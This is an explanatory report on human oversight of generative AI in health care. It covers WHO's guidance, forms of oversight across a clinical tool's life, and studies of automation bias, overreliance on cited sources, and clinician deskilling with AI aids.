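# Human oversight of generative AI in health care, from design to daily use

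## Generative AI in health care and the meaning of human oversight

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a system called a generative model to produce new text, images or other content in response to an input. The best-known kind of generative model is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text and which answers in ordinary language.

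Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in a text. They usually then refine it by having people rank alternative replies and training it towards the kind that people prefer. In use, the model builds a reply by adding one likely word after another. None of these steps compares the reply with the facts of a particular patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) says in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) that such models have no conception of what they are producing. WHO's guidance covers large multi-modal models, which include LLMs and systems that accept several kinds of input, such as text together with a scan or genetic data.

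Health services and the public use these models in four main ways. Clinical decision support software advises a clinician about a particular patient. A doctor enters symptoms and test results, and the model lists possible diagnoses or comments on a treatment plan. AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes, and related tools summarize long records. Some hospitals have a model draft replies to patients' messages for a nurse or doctor to edit and send. Members of the public also ask chatbots health questions, often with no clinician involved.

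These uses carry different risks. For decision support, WHO lists false or incomplete answers, loss of clinicians' skills, and automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For paperwork, it lists inaccuracies and answers that vary with the wording of the request. When patients use a model on their own, the risks include manipulation, loss of privacy, and care that takes place outside the health system.

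### Why a generative model is hard to oversee

Unlike generative AI, most medical AI has been built for narrow tasks, such as marking suspected bleeding on head scans. A program for that task takes one kind of image and gives one of two outputs, so a hospital can test it on a thousand scans for which it already knows the answers, count the misses and false alarms, and expect roughly similar figures on similar patients. When WHO wrote its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

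A generative model will respond to requests outside the tasks it was tested on. For example, a model used to summarise discharge letters will also answer questions about drug doses in pregnancy. Its answers also change with the phrasing of a question, so a good answer to one wording is only weak evidence that the model will answer another wording well. Developers have disclosed less and less about their training data, so testers often cannot tell whether a correct answer means that the model can solve the problem or that the same problem was in its training data.

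Generative AI's errors are also hard to see. A model that invents a drug interaction or a reference (a "hallucination") presents it in the same even prose as its correct answers. Omissions are even harder to see. A clinical note that leaves out the patient's mention of chest pain reads as smoothly as a complete one, and only someone who remembers the consultation or checks a recording can find the gap.

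A hospital's generative AI tool commonly sends text over a network to a model run by another company, which can replace or retune the model while the hospital's screen looks the same. Single-purpose devices change too. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), an analysis of how AI errors lead to injuries, cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. It also cites a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that raised more false alarms over time. But updates to a general model are harder to check. After an update to a narrow device, the hospital can repeat the original test and cover most of what the device does, whereas the original test of a general model covered only a small part of what staff now ask it to do.

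Uneven regulation also makes oversight harder. BMJ Future Health (2026) contrasts diagnostic AI in radiology, which is covered by medical device rules, with generative AI in primary care, which is often general-purpose and unregulated. A clinic that uses an unregulated product may be the first to examine it for medical use.

### What human oversight means

Human oversight means that people set limits on an AI system, check what it does, and correct or stop it. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a scoping review from 2022, distinguishes oversight from shared decision-making, in which a person and a machine work together on one patient's care. Oversight gives health professionals authority over the system's recommendations, and regulators and health systems have to secure that authority.

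Forms of human oversight differ in the person's role when the system acts. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect, as when a doctor corrects and signs an AI scribe's draft before it enters the record. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a chatbot rebooks appointments while a clerk follows the log and can take over. People above the loop set the rules and do not handle individual outputs. They decide, for instance, which questions a tool may answer, for which patients, and at what error rate the hospital switches it off. A related term in the literature is "human-in-command".

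A hospital has reason to use all of these forms of oversight together, because they catch different errors. A doctor who approves each letter can stop a wrong dose before the letter goes out, but she cannot see that the tool makes more mistakes with patients who speak through an interpreter. A committee that reads monthly figures can see that pattern, but too late to correct the individual letters. On-the-loop monitoring becomes harder as systems take more steps by themselves. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study of AI that carries out tasks as well as advising on them, concludes that clinicians may need to know the system's current state, what it has done, what it will do next and when it should stop.

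Official advice leans mostly on the approver. According to BMJ Future Health, the FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Several authors doubt that this can bear the weight. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, regard the human in the loop as more of a symbolic reassurance than a real protection, and give three reasons:

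- AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale.
- A lone reviewer, whom the arrangement presumes to be neutral, misses harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.
- Clinicians work under constraints that leave them unable to question outputs properly.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that a nominal checkpoint can meet procedural requirements while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

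These are arguments, not measurements, and they do not establish that review never works. Their point is that including a clinician's review in the workflow does not ensure that the clinician can find the error. The American Medical Informatics Association draws a similar conclusion in a proposed policy. It divides the human in the loop into design, clinical, governance and learning loops, and holds that people with the relevant expertise must have power at the right points in the system, not only at the moment of decision.

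### One tool from purpose to withdrawal

Suppose a group of primary-care clinics wants a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment plan. In WHO's terms, the developer trains the general model, the provider builds a product on it, and the deployer, here the clinic group, puts the product to use.

The clinics first decide what the tool is for. At this stage, their managers and senior clinicians can avoid choosing the wrong target for it, an error that almost nobody can repair later. A tool with the wrong target can misdirect care even when it is accurate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an older, non-generative algorithm that used spending on patients as a stand-in for their medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

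During design, two companies, the model's developer and the tool's provider, have different powers to prevent errors. Only the developer can correct the general model's training data. The provider decides what the model receives from the patient's record, what instructions accompany it, how the comments appear on screen, and when the tool should decline to comment. If the model tends to recommend drugs that the clinics do not stock, the provider can give it local guidelines to draw on. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that giving a model selected sources in this way reduces hallucinations but makes the answers somewhat worse in other respects.

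Testing is the last stage at which a mistake harms no patient. The provider and the clinics can run a silent evaluation, in which the tool works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Reviewers then compare its comments with what the clinicians did and look for groups of patients for whom it performs worse. A silent evaluation cannot show how clinicians respond to bad advice, so the clinics also need a trial with staff in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. Evidence from elsewhere will seldom replace this work. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in 2026 Chen and colleagues counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used data from real patients, including 19 prospective randomised trials.

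At launch, the clinics' managers decide who may use the tool, what training they get, how long a visit lasts and who is responsible when a warning is ignored. They can prevent harm that arises even when the tool is right. For example, if its comments lead to more referrals than the local specialists can handle, waiting times grow for everyone, including patients whose referrals had nothing to do with the tool. To notice this, the clinics need figures on referrals and waiting times from before the launch.

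In daily use, the clinician is usually the last person who can stop a wrong output from reaching a patient. Reviewers examined 1,469 encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used an LLM for decision support, and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation, so clinicians failed to stop more than half of them. The tool fully removed an existing risk in 118 encounters (8.0%). Sebin and Karaman Sebin, who summarise the study, do not give the model's version or the dates of the visits, and a harmful recommendation in the notes does not necessarily mean that a patient was injured. A safety team that collects such cases can find a recurring fault that each clinician sees only once. For this purpose, Sebin and Karaman Sebin want every incident report to record the product version, the input, the output,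 what the user did and what followed.

After a model is updated, earlier test results may no longer apply. Clinics may not know that the developer has changed the model unless their contract requires notice. With notice, the provider can hold back the new version while the clinics rerun a stored set of cases, and can return to the old version if the results are worse. Otherwise, the first sign of a change may be a clinician's remark that the model's comments have become odd.

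The person the clinics have authorised to withdraw the tool can prevent a known harm from recurring, provided the clinics agreed beforehand on what would trigger the decision, such as one very serious event or a rate of incidents above a set limit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose controls of this kind for each stage but offer no universal thresholds, and nobody has yet tested their scheme in practice. Switching the tool off is also risky if staff have come to depend on it, so the clinics need a procedure for working without it. There is little research on what happens when a health service removes an AI tool.

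### WHO's guidance on large multi-modal models

WHO released its guidance on 18 January 2024, according to its *Headlines* page. It extends WHO's general 2021 guidance on AI for health, which set out six principles, including accountability, equity and the protection of human autonomy. A later edition seems to exist, since BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), an overview on an Italian biolaw site, dates the guidance on these models to 2025. WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* page still lists the guidance.

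The 2024 text assigns each duty to the party best placed to carry it out, which is sometimes the only party able to. WHO asks developers to assess the risks to people's data before processing it, to train on properly collected data that they keep up to date, and to tell those downstream where the training data fall short. It also asks them to design for well-defined tasks and to involve clinicians and patients from the start, for which it suggests "human oversight colleges". It recommends the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that the product has failed and works back to the causes, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

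WHO gives governments the longest list of recommendations. They should assign an agency to assess and approve models for health use, as their resources permit. If a product counts as a medical device, its developer or provider should have to prove that it performs as marketed. Unapproved decision support should be used only in authorised clinical trials. Once a model is in large-scale use, independent third parties should audit it and publish the results by type of user, for example by age, race or disability. WHO also considers consumer law that would restrict phrases such as "I think" or "I suggest", because they lead people to attribute human qualities to software. A country without a capable regulator can write requirements for transparency and outside audits into its purchasing contracts.

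Deployers have to keep a model out of settings they know it is unsuitable for. They should tell users about known risks and past errors, and not in fine print. In some circumstances they should suspend a tool even if no law requires it. They are also responsible for prices and languages. However, WHO gives ministries of health and universities the task of training clinicians to resist automation bias, arguing that developers and providers lack both the interest and the expertise to ensure that professionals use a model appropriately.

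This division was contested when WHO wrote it. Several of the largest technology companies were lobbying officials in the European Union and elsewhere to examine only the risky applications, not the general models. WHO answered that providers and users cannot carry the burden alone, because they had no part in building the model and may not understand its limits. It made no recommendation on whether regulators should assess every general model regardless of its use, or on whether they should assess only the largest. The guidance is not binding, so a state that wants enforceable duties has to legislate, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

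WHO has since addressed AI in health policymaking in a discussion paper from June 2026. Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI* (2026) reports that the discussion paper recommends impact assessments before deployment, points at which a person must approve a decision, and oversight panels with mixed expertise.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

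People assigned to check an AI system also need a fair chance of succeeding. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen addressed this in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, which came from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's work with the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC. According to the program's summary, they name four conditions: the person overseeing a system must know the system, have enough time to examine its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in. Academic papers that cite the commentary use the terms epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

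The clinics' tool illustrates all four conditions. A clinician with knowledge of the system knows, for example, that it does poorly with children, and checks those comments more closely. Time means that the appointment is long enough to check a comment against the record. Authority is missing if a junior clinician must justify every departure from the tool to a manager but never has to justify agreeing with it. The ability to intervene depends on the software and the workflow. A clinician who spots a wrong referral only after the system has sent it, and cannot recall it, has not exercised oversight. If any one condition is lacking, the other three may not be enough, and clinicians can supply few of them on their own. The three authors therefore want organisations to build in these conditions at every stage, from procurement to decommissioning, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

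An institution can make human oversight checkable by writing down what *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks it to specify: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to reverse a decision, and how they document the review. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should also be able to question a recommendation and obtain a human review, and that a right to refuse AI means little unless a reasonable alternative exists.

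The argument for the four conditions is based on reasoning about how checks fail. Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that evidence that any kind of governance reduces harm to patients is still limited. The conditions are therefore more reliable for identifying weak oversight than for showing that a service is safe.

### Four criteria for monitoring

A tool can have good oversight and still not be worth using. Panels that write health guidelines often use the GRADE Evidence-to-Decision framework, a structured set of questions, to decide whether to recommend a treatment or programme. Health Tech World lists the framework among the sources of WHO's 2026 paper. Four of its criteria are also useful for monitoring a generative model after launch.

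A tool is cost-effective if its benefit, compared with the alternative, justifies its net cost, including the time staff spend checking its output. Equity concerns whether the tool widens or narrows avoidable and unfair differences in health between groups. The tool is acceptable if those it affects, such as patients, clinicians and payers, are willing to accept it and the way it distributes benefits and burdens. It is feasible if a health service can put it in place and keep it running with the staff, equipment, money and legal powers the service has.

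A tool that does well by some measures can do poorly by others. For example, an AI scribe that doctors like and a hospital can afford may still write poorer notes for patients whose accents it handles badly.

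## How clinicians come to rely too much on a model

In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians let more than half of the LLM's harmful recommendations into the final documentation. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or depending on the system more than its performance justifies. Lack of medical knowledge cannot fully explain such failures, because experienced specialists make them too. Automation bias is one cause. Lack of time is another, since a clinician who doubts an answer may have no chance to check it.

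The opposite error, underreliance, means rejecting or ignoring correct output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well on its own. Some clinicians in Kenya likewise ignored correct alerts. Teaching clinicians to distrust every output would therefore prevent some errors but cause others. Clinicians need to tell good advice from bad, and several features of generative models make that harder over time.

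### How checking declines

Overreliance can begin with good experience. A clinician who is new to a model has little reason to trust it, so she compares its first answers with her own knowledge or a reference book. Most of them are right, so she checks the next ones less closely. But a short run of correct answers is weak evidence that the model is reliable. If a model is wrong in one case out of 20, she has a 60% chance of seeing no errors in her first ten cases and a 21% chance of seeing none in her first 30. Her first cases may also be easier than the later ones.

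Dratsch and colleagues built a run of early successes into an experiment on mammography, published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade suspicious findings in the breast. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection. Since every reader began with ten correct suggestions, the experiment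 does not show how much of the deference came from that early success. A real clinic would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong so often.

Checking a model's output takes time, whether or not it turns up an error. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends two minutes per patient comparing the model's comment with the patient's record, or 50 minutes a day in total. If the model is wrong in one case out of 20, she finds about one error a day, and on more than a quarter of days she finds none. With a better model, she would find fewer errors. Improving the model can therefore weaken the checks on the errors that remain, without anyone being lazy or careless.

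An LLM's text gives a clinician few signs of where to look for errors. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), compare LLMs with the automation in aircraft. An automatic landing system has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. An LLM can confidently give a wrong answer, with reasoning that may not be valid. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, cites warnings from opinion papers and surveys that fluent and convenient output may lead people, especially inexperienced learners, to accept it too early. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the effect of fluency on automation bias as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it identified.

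A clinician who stops checking the model's answers seldom finds out which ones were wrong. A patient who received poor advice may recover anyway, see another doctor, or get worse weeks later for reasons that nobody traces to the model. The clinician takes these unnoticed errors for correct answers, so they add to her trust in the model.

People also can't easily tell from using a model whether it has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. They had already heard a lecture on AI's limitations. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could tell that the chatbot had changed their ranking,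 but apparently not whether it had improved it. The study used a single case and had no comparison group that reconsidered the case without the chatbot.

### Errors of commission and omission

Clinicians who rely too much on a model can make errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the model did not flag it.

Suppose a patient becomes breathless a few days after a long flight. If the model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and the doctor prescribes antibiotics, she makes an error of commission. If the model lists pneumonia, asthma and heart failure as possible causes, and she works through the list without ever considering a blood clot in the lung, she makes an error of omission. Checking the list won't reveal the omission, because every cause on it is reasonable. She has to think of the clot herself, which is easier if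 she has made her own list before reading the model's.

Some of the evidence on omission comes from doctors who search images with detection software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment on mammography in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected support from AI. In colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and software can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov discuss this software in a letter about Budzyń's study, published alongside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when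 the software was on. They infer that the doctors wait for the software's marks and search less systematically themselves. If so, the doctors are likely to miss the kinds of growth that the software detects badly. The software also gives no warning when the doctor withdraws the camera too fast or leaves part of the bowel wall out of view.

The argument that LLMs have a similar effect rests on analogy. A list of diagnoses directs a doctor's thinking somewhat as a mark on a screen directs her eyes, but she can ask an LLM what it has left out, and she may know the patient well enough to notice an omission herself.

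### A trial with deliberate errors

Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

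The researchers gave 22 of the physicians the model's unmodified recommendations, which contained no errors. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, using a rubric that covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

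The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

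The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. This loss occurred even though the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many real appointments, and nobody required them to use the model.

The trial did not measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. A third group without the model would have separated the two. The trial also does not show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Errors in half the cases are far more than a clinic would normally tolerate. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, but that matters less than in most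 trials, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how physicians reacted to them. Researchers in Lahore have since tested a behavioural nudge meant to reduce this bias.

### Citations that look like proof

One common remedy for hallucination is to have the model show its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what physicians do with such sources. Chanda's group at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and if not, searches again, for up to three rounds. CORA then passes the ten best passages to an LLM, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. For the test with physicians, the LLM was Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on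 its own computers in a fixed version. The researchers registered their plan on 6 June 2026, before collecting any data.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could keep or change their original choice. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

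Average accuracy hides how people treat good and bad advice, so Chanda and colleagues used two further measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right. It is the share of them in which the person adopted the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

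An ideal user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always followed the model would score 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR. The physicians averaged about 64% on RAIR and 65% on RSR, so they did not defer blindly. But their scores differed greatly depending on whether they judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Adopted correct advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
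|---|---|---|
| At least one source judged supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed. But they also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support CORA's answer.

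In the study as a whole, physicians gave up a right answer 23 times, but those are not the same 23 cases as these. CORA was wrong in 17 of them (15 plus 2). By subtraction, CORA had also given the right answer in the other six.

Physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously, because on the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. In 23 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician thought at least one source supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a source on the right topic may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes an answer look verified.

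That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the ratings may reflect something else. For example, a physician who was already unsure may have found the wrong answer persuasive and then read the sources generously. The researchers told physicians to judge the sources independently of whether they believed the answer, but nobody can verify that they did. The numbers are also small, which leaves the true size of the gap uncertain. The confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

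The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, and no group that reconsidered its own answers without seeing CORA's. Some of the 11.8-point gain may therefore have come from a second look at the question. To separate these effects, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that independently varies whether the answer is correct and how good the sources are.

The procedure may even have led physicians to check more carefully than they would in a clinic, because they had to commit to an answer first and could not continue until they had rated every source. With the voice-based system in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot*, by contrast, suggestions arrive while the doctor is still gathering information and forming a first opinion, so she may have no answer of her own to defend.

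### When help turns to harm

RAIR and RSR make it possible to estimate how accurate a model must be to do more good than harm. In this estimate, p is the share of questions that physicians answer correctly alone, and m is the share that the model answers correctly. The estimate assumes that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on questions that physicians find hard.

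The model can help only when the physician is wrong and the model is right. This happens in a share (1 − p) × m of cases, and the physician accepts the correction in a fraction RAIR of them. The model can do harm when the physician is right and the model is wrong. This happens in a share p × (1 − m) of cases, and the physician gives in in a fraction (1 − RSR) of them. The change in accuracy is the difference:

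**Change = (1 − p) × m × RAIR − p × (1 − m) × (1 − RSR)**

In the DKFZ study, p was 0.708, RAIR was 0.643 and RSR was 0.646. With these values, the formula gives zero when m is about 0.57. As an illustration, physicians who behaved like those in the study would do worse with a model than without it if the model were right less than about 57% of the time.

How accurate a model must be to help physicians depends heavily on how accurate they are without it. With the same RAIR and RSR, physicians who are right half the time benefit from a model that is right more than about 36% of the time, while physicians who are right 90% of the time need one that is right more than about 83% of the time. A model that makes a trainee more accurate can therefore make a specialist less accurate.

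Persuasive sources also raise the break-even point. If physicians treated all advice the way they treated advice with a source that seemed to support it, the model would have to be right about 67% of the time to break even. If they treated all advice the way they treated advice without such a source, 36% would be enough, but they would also gain much less from a good model.

CORA was well above these levels. Going by the study's counts, it was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). At that accuracy, the formula predicts a gain of 13.3 points, but the researchers observed 11.8. The prediction was too high mainly because the formula assumes that physicians and CORA make errors independently, and they did not. Both were wrong in 44 decisions, where independence would predict about 27. Because they tended to fail on the same questions, CORA had fewer chances to correct physicians or mislead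 them. The formula also ignores the six cases in which physicians abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it.

The margin could be much smaller on harder material. Chanda and colleagues also tested CORA on open-ended questions from case reports published since the start of 2025, too late for the models to have seen them in training. CORA answered 62.2% correctly with Llama-4 Scout and 80.5% with GPT-5, counting only questions for which it classified the evidence it found as sufficient. At 62.2%, the formula gives physicians a gain of only about two points. This figure is again an illustration, because physicians' own accuracy and habits of trust would probably differ on such cases. The formula also counts every mistake equally, although missing a melanoma is worse than prescribing an unnecessary cream.

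### Loss of skill after long use

The formula treats the physician's unaided accuracy, p, as fixed, but using the aid for months or years may lower it. Such a loss of a person's own ability after working with an automated aid is called deskilling. Much of the recent debate about deskilling in medicine concerns the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

Four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced ENDO-AID CADe, Olympus's software for detecting polyps, in late 2021. The software marks a spot on a video image and is not generative. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This allowed Budzyń and colleagues to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction to let the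 doctors get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

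In the same later months, the detection rate with the software on was 25.3%. This was higher than the 22.4% with it off, but no better than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may overstate its benefit for this reason. If doctors in a trial use the software on some days, their performance on the other days may no longer represent ordinary care.

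There are several reasons to doubt that the software caused the fall. The researchers used past records and could not control which patients came. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the additional patients may have differed in ways the records do not capture. The largest declines came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Reassuringly, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and the fall in all adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant.

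The fall was also surprisingly fast. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with so much experience would not normally change much within a few months, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain the result. But by the same argument, it is odd that they would lose a skill in three months, and a loss of attention fits better. The researchers themselves suggest that people who are used to support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a lapse would still harm patients on days without AI, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

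Van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or misleading. The detection rate cannot show whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

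A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with version 2 of the detection software GI Genius, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards.

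The Norwegian result weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. For experienced doctors, its margin of uncertainty still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors also used different software, and the researchers counted polyps by size, while the Polish team counted adenomas. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The two papers also share an author, Yuichi Mori.

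Neither study shows what happens to a doctor's reasoning after a year with an LLM. Detecting polyps depends mainly on visual attention, while an LLM may take over listing diagnoses and weighing evidence. Colonoscopy also has a standard measure of performance that predates the software, while most areas of medicine have none. Ong and colleagues note that clinicians rarely have their diagnostic performance measured regularly after their specialty exams, and mention image graders in the UK's diabetic eye screening programme as one of the few exceptions. A hospital that wants to find out whether an LLM weakens its doctors' reasoning would have to start measuring that reasoning before introducing the model.

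### Trainees who never acquire the skill

People who learn medicine with AI from the start face a different danger. Ong and colleagues use the term "never skilling" for failing to acquire an ability, and "mis-skilling" for learning it wrongly. A before-and-after study like the Polish one cannot detect either problem, because these people have no earlier ability to compare with. Researchers would have to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it.

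Some evidence from colonoscopy suggests that doctors can use detection software without losing skill. Pedersen and colleagues also followed seven doctors who had each done between 100 and 1,000 procedures before the study. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, but doctors with high rates did more of the procedures in that phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the rate was about the same as at the start, so the doctors had performed better with the software but learned little from it. The result is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

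*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with detection software and those who had trained conventionally. It concluded that early training with the software improved later performance. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

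A beginner may learn what a polyp looks like from seeing one marked on a screen, but she may learn less from an LLM that supplies a finished diagnosis, because she can skip the reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the risk to independent reasoning mainly to trainees using an LLM to get answers rather than for structured reflection. Ong and colleagues cite growing evidence that learners who use AI tools gain shallower knowledge than those who direct their own study. They suggest that teachers should perhaps withhold AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic competence.

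Hayden and colleagues' results point to a problem with that advice. The students who were least accurate beforehand benefited most from the chatbot. A hospital that denies trainees an LLM may therefore sacrifice some accuracy for current patients so that future patients have better doctors.

### Services without a fallback

A whole service can become dependent on a model even if each of its clinicians could still do the work without it. Suppose a clinic introduces an AI scribe and its doctors finish their notes sooner. The clinic shortens appointments from 20 minutes to 15 and lets two medical secretaries go, which are both sensible decisions while the scribe works. A year later, the scribe fails for three days. The doctors still know how to write notes, but the schedule leaves no time for it, and the secretaries who used to help have left.

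Relying too much on a tool can matter even if the tool does not fail completely. A supplier may raise its price, withdraw it, or replace the model with one that does worse on the clinic's patients. The clinic can in theory switch the tool off, but it may keep one it no longer trusts because it has no other way to get through the day's appointments. Figures on how well staff perform with the tool will not reveal this dependence. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that health organisations measure performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In October 2026, Diaz reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

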